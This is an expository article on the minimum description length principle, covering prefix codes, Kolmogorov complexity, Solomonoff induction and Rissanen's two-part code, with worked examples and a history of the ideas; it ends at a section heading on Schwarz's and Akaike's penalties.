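# The minimum description length principle: its origin in algorithmic information theory and its use for model selection and for forecasting

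## Code lengths, probabilities and the two tasks of inference

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for drawing conclusions from data. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) give its broadest form, which is that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of them. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the principle in 1978. He drew partly on the work of Andrei Kolmogorov, who in the 1960s had measured the regularity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No procedure can find the shortest program for every string, so Rissanen instead used codes whose lengths a statistician can calculate. Researchers have since used MDL mostly to choose between statistical models, and sometimes to make forecasts.

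### Overfitting

Suppose someone measures a quantity at times 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.8 and 5.1. The points lie close to a straight line, and the line with the smallest squared error comes within 0.21 of every point. A polynomial of degree four passes through all five exactly. (For any n points at different times, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less has no error at all.) At time 6 the line predicts 5.99 and the polynomial 11.1; at time 7 the line predicts 6.98 and the polynomial 28.4. If the quantity grows by one unit per time step and the instrument is slightly off each time, the line's predictions are nearly right and the polynomial's are far off, because its extra coefficients fit the instrument's errors.

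This is overfitting, which Grünwald defines in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) as selecting an overly complex model that fits the observed data very well but predicts future data very badly.

Two words need fixing here, because everyday usage blurs them. A hypothesis is a single probability distribution over possible data. The line with intercept 0.05 and slope 0.99 becomes a hypothesis once we add a statement about the errors, for example that they follow a bell curve of a certain width. A model is a whole family of hypotheses of the same form, such as all straight lines, or all coins of unknown bias. Choosing the degree of the polynomial is therefore choosing a model, while choosing the coefficients as well is choosing a hypothesis. (Grünwald's own term for a single distribution is "point hypothesis".)

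Goodness of fit alone is not enough to choose between models. A straight line is a fourth-degree polynomial whose higher-order coefficients are zero, so the best-fitting fourth-degree polynomial fits any data at least as well as the best-fitting line. Grünwald and Roos point out that choosing among nested models by best fit selects the largest one except on very special data.

In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the k symbols before it. If we allow chains of every order, then for any binary string of n symbols there is a chain of order n − 1 that has the first n − 1 symbols as its starting state and gives the last one probability 1. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses this chain to show that a search for the best fit ends with a hypothesis that gives the data probability 1 and contains only a copy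 of them.

### Codes and the Kraft inequality

MDL puts a price on that copy. To see how, we need a little of the theory of codes.

A code assigns a string of bits, the codeword, to each possible message. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave a small example that serves well here. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code is:

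| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The code here is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader can therefore split a stream of bits into letters without commas. For example, 1001110 can only be read as BADA. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 01 is not a prefix code, because 0 is the beginning of 01, and the string 010 could stand for ab or ca. Considering only prefix codes does not require longer codewords, because any code whose streams can be split in only one way has a prefix code with the same lengths.

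Short codewords are a limited resource. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies the Kraft inequality:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1.$$

For Shannon's code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the largest value possible. The codeword for D cannot be shortened to two bits while the others stay the same, because the sum would rise to 9/8. To see why the sum cannot exceed 1, suppose a fair coin is tossed to produce a stream of bits. The stream opens with a given codeword of length L with probability $2^{-L}$. It cannot open with two different codewords, because no codeword is the beginning of another. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

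The converse also holds: for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths. Shannon built such a code from probabilities. He ordered the messages from most to least probable, and for each one added up the probabilities of all the messages before it. He then wrote that total in binary, to as many places as $\log(1/p)$ rounded up, where p is the message's own probability. For the four letters the totals are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and their binary digits after the point are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which is the code in the table.

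### Length equals minus log probability

In the table, each codeword's length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the letter's probability. For example, a letter with probability 1/8 has a codeword of −log(1/8) = 3 bits. MDL rests on this correspondence, which holds in both directions. Given a distribution P, there is a prefix code with lengths −log P(x), rounded up to whole bits. Given a prefix code with lengths L(x), the numbers $2^{-L(x)}$ form a probability distribution if we assign any missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. Code lengths and probabilities are therefore the same quantity on two scales, and shortening the description of some data means finding a distribution that makes those data more probable.

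Rounding code lengths to whole bits matters when we code single symbols, but it has little effect on long messages. If each symbol in a binary string is a 1 with probability 1/5, the ideal lengths are about 0.32 bits for a 0 and 2.32 bits for a 1. No codeword is shorter than one bit, so coding symbol by symbol saves nothing. If we instead treat a string of 10,000 symbols as a single message and build one code for all such strings, rounding adds at most one bit in total. A string with 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s takes about 7,219 bits, so the extra bit is negligible. The MDL literature therefore drops the rounding and allows fractional lengths. For the same reason, MDL needs only the lengths, not actual codewords.

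One can use the code that corresponds to P without believing that P produced the data, because the correspondence is purely arithmetic. If P did produce the data, the code with lengths −log P(x) has the smallest expected length of all codes. On Shannon's source, his code averages 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that uses two bits for every letter. On a source where the four letters are equally likely, Shannon's code averages 2.25 bits, so the two-bit code is shorter.

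### Most strings have no short description

Why should a short description count as evidence of anything? The answer is a matter of counting. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits. Fix any code for them, and ask how many it can shorten by more than k bits. Each of those needs its own codeword of at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of bit strings of length 1 up to n − k − 1 is

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-k-1} < 2^{\,n-k}.$$

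For any code, the fraction of strings of a given length that it shortens by more than k bits is less than $2^{-k}$. If a fair coin produced the string, all strings of that length are equally probable, so the chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

The same bound holds for sources other than a fair coin, and Grünwald's book calls the general version the no-hypercompression inequality. Suppose the data come from P, and let Q be the distribution corresponding to any rival code. The rival saves at least k bits over the code for P exactly on those strings x where $Q(x) \ge 2^k P(x)$, or equivalently $P(x) \le 2^{-k} Q(x)$. Since Q(x) sums to at most 1, the total probability of these strings under P is at most $2^{-k}$. A large saving is therefore evidence against P, because either something very improbable has happened or the data have a structure that P leaves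 out.

Suppose we have three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has exactly four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Fewer than $2^{7213}$ strings have that proportion, so we can describe this one in little more than 7,200 bits by giving the proportion and the string's position in a list of all of them. Those strings make up less than $2^{-2787}$ of all strings of 10,000 bits. Finding a short description of the data means placing it in a tiny set that the code singled out beforehand.

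The code must be chosen beforehand because, once the data are known, anyone can devise a code in which the codeword for exactly those data is the single bit 1. The counting bound does not apply to such a code, which has the same problem as the Markov chain of order n − 1. A fair description must include whatever the code's author learned from the data, and this removes the exact polynomial's advantage. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Vitányi and Li, gives the example of a set of n points of which all but one lie on a parabola. Every coefficient and every coordinate takes d bits. The parabola needs 3d bits for its coefficients and 2d for the stray point, a total of 5d. The polynomial through every point needs nd bits for its n coefficients. A straight line has fewer coefficients but leaves n − 2 points to specify one by one, so its total is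 at least nd. With more than five points, the parabola gives the shortest description. The bit counts are crude, since real measurements never lie exactly on a curve, but the example shows how measuring both simplicity and fit in bits can settle the trade-off between them.

### Description and forecast

A forecast is a probability distribution over what happens next. The usual score for a forecast in the MDL literature is log loss, which is −log p if the forecast gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. Someone who gave outcome D a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits when D occurs, which is also the length of D's codeword in Shannon's code. Over a whole sequence, the losses add up to the sequence's code length. Rissanen and others used this identity in the 1980s.

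Log loss can also be justified without reference to codes. It is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 minimises their expected loss by saying 0.7. It is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Grünwald and Roos note that it is essentially the only score with both properties.

It would be natural to conclude that the best description also gives the best forecast. Vitányi and Li have a counterexample small enough to check by hand. A coin has a probability of heads of either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far gives the first possibility probability 2/3 and the second 1/3. Which hypothesis is best? Clearly the first. In code lengths it costs −log(2/3) ≈ 0.58 bits against 1.58 bits for its rival. Someone who adopts it will forecast heads with probability 1/3. But the probability that the next toss gives heads,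 on the evidence stated, is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

The forecast 4/9 has an expected log loss of about 0.991 bits, and the forecast 1/3 has an expected loss of about 1.029 bits. A forecast of 1/2, which ignores the evidence, has a loss of 1 bit. Here the best single hypothesis gives a worse forecast of the next toss than using no hypothesis at all, because forecasting from it alone leaves out the one-in-three chance that the coin leans the other way.

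The forecast 4/9 does not help identify which coin is on the table. It is an average over two hypotheses, and no coin in the example has that bias. Choosing a hypothesis or a model is thus a separate task from forecasting, and Grünwald's book treats the two as separate applications of MDL. He also remarks that the earliest form of the principle, which describes a hypothesis first and then the data with its help, makes it clear how to choose a hypothesis but not immediately how to predict.

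The gap between the two answers depends on how much uncertainty about the hypotheses remains after the evidence is in. In the coin example, each further tail doubles the odds in favour of the 1/3 coin, and each head halves them. Once the further tosses have produced nine more tails than heads, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the averaged forecast is 0.3337, practically the same as the forecast of the single best hypothesis. With many candidates, or with a list of candidates that omits the true source, it is much less obvious that more data will close the gap.

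A forecast of either kind must assume that future data will share at least some of the regularities of past data, and no code length can supply that assumption. Grünwald says that no method of inference can be expected to work without it. Rissanen built MDL to find the best description of the data in hand, which leaves the question of when that description also forecasts well and when the forecast should come from another source.

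## 1964 to 1978: Solomonoff and Kolmogorov measure regularity by program length

The theory of shortest programs began with a question about forecasting. In 1956 Ray Solomonoff, who had studied physics in Chicago and discussed induction there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, went to the summer conference at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts an exchange he had there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem amounted to finding the input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning did not fit this form. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the beginning and then carried on, its continuation would surely be a reasonable prediction. The discussion stalled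 there, because countless machines print the same beginning and then continue differently.

Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to machines with shorter descriptions, and he circulated the idea in a report in November 1960. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) assigned sequences prior probabilities according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print them, and warned that he had few rigorous results. Kolmogorov arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1963 and 1964 while studying information and randomness, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. Gregory Chaitin was the third to find it. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, though he referred to Solomonoff's papers from 1968 on.

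### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The program must be written in a universal language, one that can express every computation, such as Pascal, Lisp or C. Grünwald's three 10,000-bit strings, described earlier, illustrate the definition.

The program "repeat 2,500 times: print 0001; then halt" produces the repeated 0001 and takes fewer than 400 bits, even at eight bits per character, so K is below 400 for that string. The counting bound applies to programs as it does to any code, so the shortest program for the coin tosses is very probably little more than "print" followed by the whole string in quotation marks.

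For the string with four times as many 0s as 1s, a program can go through all strings of 10,000 bits in alphabetical order, skip those that do not have exactly 2,000 1s, and print the $i$th string that remains. The number $i$ takes at most 7,213 bits, and the instructions add a few hundred more. The program may have to step through nearly $2^{10000}$ strings, but K counts only a program's length, not its running time. Most strings with this proportion of 1s have no program much shorter than this one. The instructions describe what is regular about the string, and $i$ only picks it out from the others with the same regularity. Kolmogorov later made this split precise with his minimal sufficient statistic.

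Grünwald adds the example of π. A short program can generate its digits from a series expansion, and printing the first million takes about 20 extra bits to specify where to stop. Single digits and pairs of digits appear in π about as often as in random digits, so counting them alone would reveal nothing to compress.

### Two languages, one constant

All these lengths depend on the programming language. Take two universal languages, A and B, and write $K_A(x)$ and $K_B(x)$ for the complexity of x in each. Because B is universal, someone can write a compiler in B for programs in A, which is a program that reads an A-program and carries it out. Let $c_{AB}$ be the length of this compiler. Put it in front of the shortest A-program for x and the result is a B-program that prints x. Therefore

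$$K_B(x) \le K_A(x) + c_{AB}.$$

Swapping the languages gives the same inequality with a compiler of length $c_{BA}$, so the two complexities differ by at most the larger of the two constants, neither of which depends on x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved this result, the invariance theorem.

The constant hardly matters for long data. If the compilers take 100,000 bits, the shortest program lengths in the two languages differ by at most one per cent for any string that needs ten million bits. But fifty measurements of ten bits each make only 500 bits of data, and the theorem then allows the lengths to differ by two hundred times the length of the data. People most need help choosing between hypotheses when samples are small, and Grünwald counts the constant as one of two obstacles to using K in practice.

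The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. As Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, it applies to two languages that are fixed before the data grow. If the data come first, a suitable pair of languages can make the difference as large as anyone likes. Such a pair can be built from any universal language and any string s. In the new language, a program that begins with 0 prints s and halts, and a program that begins with 1 does whatever the rest of it would do in the old language. The new language is still universal, and s now has a complexity of one bit, while no other string has become more than one bit more complex. Choosing a language after seeing the data is the same cheat as choosing a code after seeing the data, and the remedy for both is to choose beforehand.

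### Why no program computes K

The other obstacle Grünwald describes is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings, shortest first, computes each one's complexity, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some number N. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but fewer than $2^{N+1}$ programs of N bits or fewer.

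The second program consists of the first program, a few lines of search, and the number N. Suppose everything except N takes 100,000 bits, and let N be one million. N has 20 binary digits, but takes perhaps 40 bits if the program must also mark where the number ends. So a program of about 100,040 bits prints a string that, by construction, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist. A longer first program would lead to the same contradiction with a larger N, because the number of bits needed to write N grows only logarithmically. A program that returned the shortest program for every x is also impossible, because the length of its output would give us K(x).

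Hutter (2000) notes in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that a computer can approximate K(x) from above. It runs all programs side by side, giving each a few more steps in every round, and records the shortest one so far that has printed x and halted. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt, or may run forever.

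### Forecasting with every program at once

In his 1960 report, Solomonoff began with the rule that a sequence whose shortest description has n bits gets the prior probability $2^{-n}$. Gács and Vitányi describe three problems with this rule. There are $2^n$ binary strings of each length n, so giving each of them the weight $2^{-n}$ adds 1 to the total for every length, and the total is infinite. All the probabilities are powers of two, so no forecast made from them could equal 1/3. The rule also uses only the shortest description, although a sequence usually has many.

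The form in use today, which rests on work by Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, removes all three difficulties. Feed a universal computer an endless stream of fair coin tosses as its program, and let it read bits when it needs them and print symbols as it goes. The prior probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over all inputs p that make the computer print x, perhaps followed by more symbols, and that end at the bit where it first does so. Each term is the probability that the tosses begin with p. After x, Solomonoff forecasts a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

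The same quantity has a second reading that is closer to statistics. Every distribution corresponds to a code, and a decoder for that code turns fair coin tosses into data from the distribution. (With Shannon's code for the letters A to D, for instance, half of all toss sequences begin with 0 and decode to an A.) Now call a hypothesis P computable if some program can calculate its probabilities, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that does so. With probability about $2^{-K(P)}$ the random input to the universal computer happens to begin with a decoder for P, and from then on the computer prints data from P. Adding up over all hypotheses gives

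$$M(x) \approx \sum_P 2^{-K(P)}\, P(x),$$

where, as Hutter states, the two sides agree up to a constant factor. So the forecast is a mixture forecast over every computable hypothesis, with prior weights that halve for each additional bit of description. After the data x, the weight of P is proportional to $2^{-K(P)}P(x)$.

This procedure never selects a single program, and an example with three hypotheses shows the effect. The first hypothesis is that every symbol is 1, the second is a fair coin, and each has a prior weight of 1/4. The third is that ten 1s come first and then only 0s, which takes longer to describe and has a weight of 1/1,024. After ten 1s the first hypothesis has nearly all the weight, and the mixture forecasts another 1 with probability 0.996. If the next symbol is a 0 instead, the mixture has a log loss of 7.8 bits, while someone who had adopted only the first hypothesis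 would have given that symbol probability zero and had an infinite loss. The first hypothesis is then ruled out, the third has 8/9 of the weight and the coin has 1/9, so the mixture forecasts another 0 with probability 17/18.

Summing over all descriptions and using only the shortest one give similar code lengths. If the shortest input that makes the computer print x has 1,000 bits, a bound from Gács and Vitányi puts −log M(x) between 980 and 1,000. They conclude that forecasting from the shortest explanation is not too different from forecasting from all of them. But a forecast of the next symbol is a ratio of two such probabilities and often depends on a fraction of a bit, so agreement to within 20 bits does not guarantee similar forecasts.

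M has the technical flaw that M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another symbol. Solomonoff rescaled the two values to add up to M(x) again, and argued about this for a long time with Levin, who was content to leave the gap. A complete list makes the gap unavoidable, because no program can list all proper computable distributions without also listing some with the same defect.

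### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his forecasts become accurate. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, state the theorem for any countable list of hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis on the list is the true source of the data and has prior weight w. The error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability, summed over the possible next symbols. The expected total error over the whole future is at most ln(1/w).

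The proof starts from the fact that the mixture is a sum with no negative terms. One of the terms is wP(x), so for every sequence x

$$M(x) \ge w\,P(x), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

To encode any sequence, the mixture never needs more than log(1/w) bits beyond what the true source needs. In the example above, log(1/w) is 10 for the third hypothesis. That hypothesis needs 0 bits to encode ten 1s and a 0, and the mixture needs 9.8. Whatever follows, the mixture will never need more than 10 bits beyond what that hypothesis needs.

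The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given those before it. The logarithm above is therefore a sum with one term for each forecast. Let the true probability that the next symbol is a 1 be p, and let the mixture's forecast be m. The expected value of the term for this forecast is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m},$$

and the expected sum of all such terms is at most ln(1/w). It remains to show that each of them is at least $2(p-m)^2$, which is the squared error for the symbol 1 plus the equal squared error for the symbol 0. Hold p fixed, subtract $2(p-m)^2$ from the expression, and differentiate with respect to m. The derivative is

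$$(m-p)\left(\frac{1}{m(1-m)} - 4\right).$$

Since m(1 − m) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until m = p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. This completes the proof for binary data. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff gives the bound as half of ln(1/w) because he counts only the error for the symbol 1.

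Suppose a source needs 1,000 bits to describe. Its weight is $2^{-1000}$, and the total error is at most 693. In expectation, the mixture then misjudges the probability of a 1 by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times, even in an endless sequence. Those errors could come at any point, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a sample of a few hundred observations. Still, the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the source's description, whereas the bound that Poland and Hutter could prove for forecasts from a single best hypothesis is of the order of 1/w, which grows exponentially with that length.

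Gács and Vitányi illustrate how much the theorem covers with a sequence that has the binary digits of π in its even positions and coin tosses in its odd ones. The mixture's forecasts approach certainty at the even positions and 1/2 at the odd ones, without any advance information that the two kinds of position differ.

### Whose machine?

The weight w depends on the universal computer, and the theory does not say which computer to use. Defenders reply that it makes no difference in the long run. If the data come from a computable source, the forecasts made with any two machines converge with probability one to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. But the constant between two machines can be as large as one likes, so the long run may be very long. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such forecasters there are sequences on which their forecasts never come together. (The theorem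 does not exclude this, because such sequences have probability zero under every computable source.)

According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff long thought the method's dependence on the choice of machine was a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but later accepted the choice as a subjective part of the method. By 2008 he treated it as an advantage, because a researcher who knows which concepts matter in a field can build a machine in which those concepts have short definitions. The true source then has a shorter description, and the bound on the error falls. He also considered a forecaster that has answered many algebra questions with small errors and suddenly meets questions about linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the bound rises and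 allows for the new errors.

This is a sensible way to use the method, but the prior can no longer be called objective. The machine now serves the same purpose as a prior distribution in ordinary Bayesian statistics, so with little data the forecasts will largely reflect what the researcher built into the machine.

### Must nature be computable?

The theorem also assumes that the true source is on the list, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. For other sources, as Gács and Vitányi say, there is no bound. The usual reply is that the list is enormous, since it includes every hypothesis that a statistician could use to compute a forecast. But the statistician Schervish, quoted by Sterkenburg, remarked in 1985 that he knew of no reason why nature should be limited to what statisticians can compute.

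A better reply drops the assumption. The inequality M(x) ≥ wP(x) holds for every sequence, whatever its source, so we can treat P as a rival forecaster instead of the source of the data. On any data, the total log loss of the mixture exceeds that of a computable rival by at most log(1/w), where w is the rival's weight. So if any computable method forecasts a sequence well, the mixture does too. In 2016 Sterkenburg thought this the more interesting way to understand Solomonoff's theory, because it places the computability restriction on forecasting methods, where it seems natural, rather than on nature.

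Solomonoff's mixture is not computable, although the forecasters it competes with are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the reason in 1963, when he was arguing against Carnap. For any computable forecaster, a program can build a sequence by computing the forecast at each step and then adding a symbol that the forecast makes no more likely than the other. The forecaster loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, while a rival that uses the program to predict it loses nothing. No computable forecaster therefore learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture does, so no computer can run it. By 2026 Sterkenburg had concluded that relaxing the demand for computability does not help. If the rivals include forecasters whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, as in Levin's framework, the mixture's own forecasts fall outside even that wider class.

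### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Solomonoff's theory has often seemed to prove this advice sound, because his forecaster favours continuations with short descriptions and provably converges to the truth for every computable source.

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper criticizes this argument using a result that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They proved that the forecasters obtained by feeding coin tosses to universal computers are exactly the mixtures over the hypotheses on Levin's list, with any positive weights that a program can approach from below. We can therefore describe the same forecasters without mentioning simplicity. Under this description, the first step of the argument says that they assume a computable source, and the second says that they succeed if the source is computable, so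 the argument is circular.

The proof of the theorem also supports this, since it assumes only that w is positive. If the fair coin has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and some contrived hypothesis has a weight of 1/4, the forecasts for a fair coin will still converge, with a total error of at most 693. With infinitely many hypotheses, the weights have to shrink towards zero for their sum to be finite. Any forecaster must therefore treat most hypotheses as improbable, but the theorem does not require these to be the ones with long programs.

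Weighting by program length gives the smallest error bounds for simple sources, so we learn fastest when the truth is simple. A defender of Occam's razor can cite this in its favor, but whether it is an advantage depends on how often the truth is simple, which is what the argument for the razor was supposed to establish.

### An ideal that nobody can run

In a 2009 abstract, Solomonoff maintained that the incomputability of his method does not prevent its practical use. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he suggests collecting a set of hypotheses with as much total weight as possible in the time available, and forecasting with those. With more time, the forecasts get closer to those of the ideal method.

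Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that this defence conflicts with the earlier one. Defenders say that the choice of machine is not a problem because all machines lead to the same forecasts in the end, and that incomputability is not a problem because computable approximations exist. But computable approximations made with different machines do not always converge to the same forecasts, so defenders who rely on them can no longer use convergence to justify an arbitrary choice of machine.

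Sterkenburg also objects to the idea of approximating Solomonoff's ideal. For any forecasting method that a computer can run, one can design a universal machine and a time limit under which that method counts as an approximation. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no such method, unless it comes with reasons for preferring one machine or one approximation to another. He thinks it is better to work out which assumptions a method makes and which data they suit.

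Rissanen responded in a similar spirit. He named algorithmic complexity as his main inspiration, but held that almost everything about it had to change before anyone could use it. Grünwald describes the change as scaling down. One gives up universal languages and uses a code narrow enough that the shortest description it allows can be calculated, and wide enough to capture the regularities that are plausible in the problem at hand. Such a code will miss some patterns. For example, a code that only exploits the proportion of 1s cannot compress the digits of π. Putnam's argument applies to every forecaster that a computer can run, so no practical method could catch every pattern.

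## 1978: Rissanen's two-part code

Rissanen was an engineer who needed lengths he could calculate, so he scaled the theory down. He took his doctorate in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, at the Helsinki University of Technology in 1965, and did most of the work while employed at IBM in Stockholm. In 1966 he moved to IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, California, which let him study whatever interested him. He left once, in 1973–74, to hold a chair of control theory in Linköping, Sweden. In an interview quoted in an obituary in the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2020), he called this move disastrous because he didn't like the field, being a professor, or the climate. But in Sweden he came across the ideas of Chaitin, Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish logician who had defined what it means for a single sequence to be random. He recalled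 that these ideas "set my mind in fire".

Around 1975, back in San Jose, Rissanen invented both MDL and a practical form of arithmetic coding, which he thought were closely connected. Arithmetic coding encodes a long string as a single message without a table of codewords, which would have $2^{10000}$ entries for strings of 10,000 bits. Instead, the coder repeatedly narrows an interval. With Shannon's four letters, A gets the numbers from 0 to 1/2, B those from 1/2 to 3/4, C those from 3/4 to 7/8, and D the rest. To encode BADA, the coder starts with B's interval, from 1/2 to 3/4. The letter A takes the first half of that, up to 5/8. D takes the last eighth of the new interval, from 39/64 to 40/64, and the final A takes the first half again, from 78/128 to 79/128. The width of this interval, 1/128, is the probability of BADA, and the seven binary digits of 78/128, 1001110, identify the interval.

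Shannon's table gives the same seven digits, but the interval method also works when the probabilities are not powers of two and when they change from one symbol to the next. The coder needs only the probability of each symbol given the ones before it. Encoding the data is therefore routine once the distribution is given, and the open question is which distribution to use.

Control engineers faced a form of this question when they fit a model to a record of a process they wanted to control. In such a model, each value might depend on the previous p values plus a random shock. The coefficients are real numbers and p is a whole number. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable, gives the coefficients once p is fixed, but it never favours a smaller p. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) proposed estimating p and the coefficients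 together by minimising the number of digits needed to write down the record, which depends on the model and its parameters.

### What he kept and what he replaced

Rissanen kept Kolmogorov's measure, the total length of a description from which the data can be recovered exactly. He replaced the programs with codes that correspond to the probability distributions in chosen statistical models. Kontoyiannis, an information theorist who reviewed one of Rissanen's later books, considers this a natural way to restrict the descriptions so that the shortest can be computed.

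It might seem that the length of the data is then just −log P(data) for the best-fitting P. Kontoyiannis points out that this is wrong, because a reader cannot decode the data without knowing which distribution the writer used. The description therefore has two parts. Write H for a hypothesis, D for the data, L(H) for the number of bits that state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) for the number that state the data with its help. The two-part code selects the H that minimises

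$$L(H) + L(D\mid H), \qquad L(D\mid H) = -\log P(D\mid H).$$

To select a model, one chooses the smallest model that contains the winning hypothesis. Grünwald illustrates the idea with a table of the heights from which an object was dropped and the times it took to land. A writer can shorten the table by giving the coefficients of the second-degree polynomial in Newton's law, then the heights, and then only the small differences between the measured times and those the law predicts.

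Rissanen did not derive his criterion from Kolmogorov's theory, but he recalled being excited by its ideas and credited it as his inspiration, though he changed nearly all of it. His criterion relies on the Kraft inequality and a standard approximation from statistics, and needs neither a universal language nor the invariance theorem. According to Grünwald, Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work at the time, and his other inspiration was a selection criterion by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike. *Modeling by shortest data description* cites Kolmogorov's paper on defining information, Akaike's work, a survey of how engineers identify systems, and Rissanen's own paper on arithmetic coding, which fits this account.

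"Inspired by" is the better phrase for how the two-part code relates to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The one mathematical link is that putting a decoder in front of a two-part description turns it into a program, so the two-part length plus the decoder's length is an upper bound on K(x). But the bound may be very loose, as it is for the digits of π, and the hypothesis that gives the lowest bound need not be related to the shortest program.

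### The price of a parameter

We need a value for L(H) to use the rule. The bias of a coin is a real number, and writing it out exactly could take infinitely many digits, so we have to round it. Coarser rounding makes L(H) smaller but the encoded data longer, because the rounded bias fits the data less well.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the proportion of heads in n tosses, and suppose the writer may only use biases spaced s apart. There are about 1/s of these between 0 and 1, so naming one takes about log(1/s) bits. The nearest is at most s/2 away from $\hat\theta$. The data are shortest at $\hat\theta$ itself, so a small error δ has no first-order effect on their length, and the second-order effect is

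$$\frac{n\,\delta^2}{2\,\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}.$$

This is in natural-logarithm units, or nats, each of which is 1.44 bits. With the largest possible error, δ = s/2, the full cost of stating a rounded bias is

$$\ln\frac{1}{s} + \frac{n\,s^2}{8\,\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s = 2\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$. For a coin that comes up heads about half the time, this is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 tosses the biases should be 0.1 apart, so one decimal place is enough. With 10,000 tosses they should be 0.01 apart, which takes two decimal places.

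At this spacing, rounding lengthens the code for the data by at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits. Greater precision could save no more than that, while each halving of the spacing adds a whole bit to the code for the parameter. The extra digits would also mean little. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.05, so the second decimal place is mostly noise.

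Naming one of $\sqrt{n}$ values takes ½ log n bits. The same argument applies to each parameter of a larger model, provided that every new observation adds about the same amount of information about all of them. With k parameters the total becomes

$$-\log P(D\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log n.$$

This leaves out everything that does not grow with n, including the 0.72 bits, the range of a parameter, and the bits that name the model. These hardly matter for large samples but can decide the choice of model for small ones. If the measurements are real numbers, the writer has to round them too, but Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, notes that this adds the same number of bits under every hypothesis and so does not affect the choice.

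Lanterman also notes that in 1978 Rissanen treated the rounding error as equally likely to fall anywhere between two allowed values and minimised the average code length. In 1983 he switched to the worst case used above, which requires no assumption about where the error falls. Averaging makes the best spacing wider by a factor of √3, a difference of less than one bit per parameter, and leaves the ½ log n term unchanged.

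### Schwarz's penalty and Akaike's

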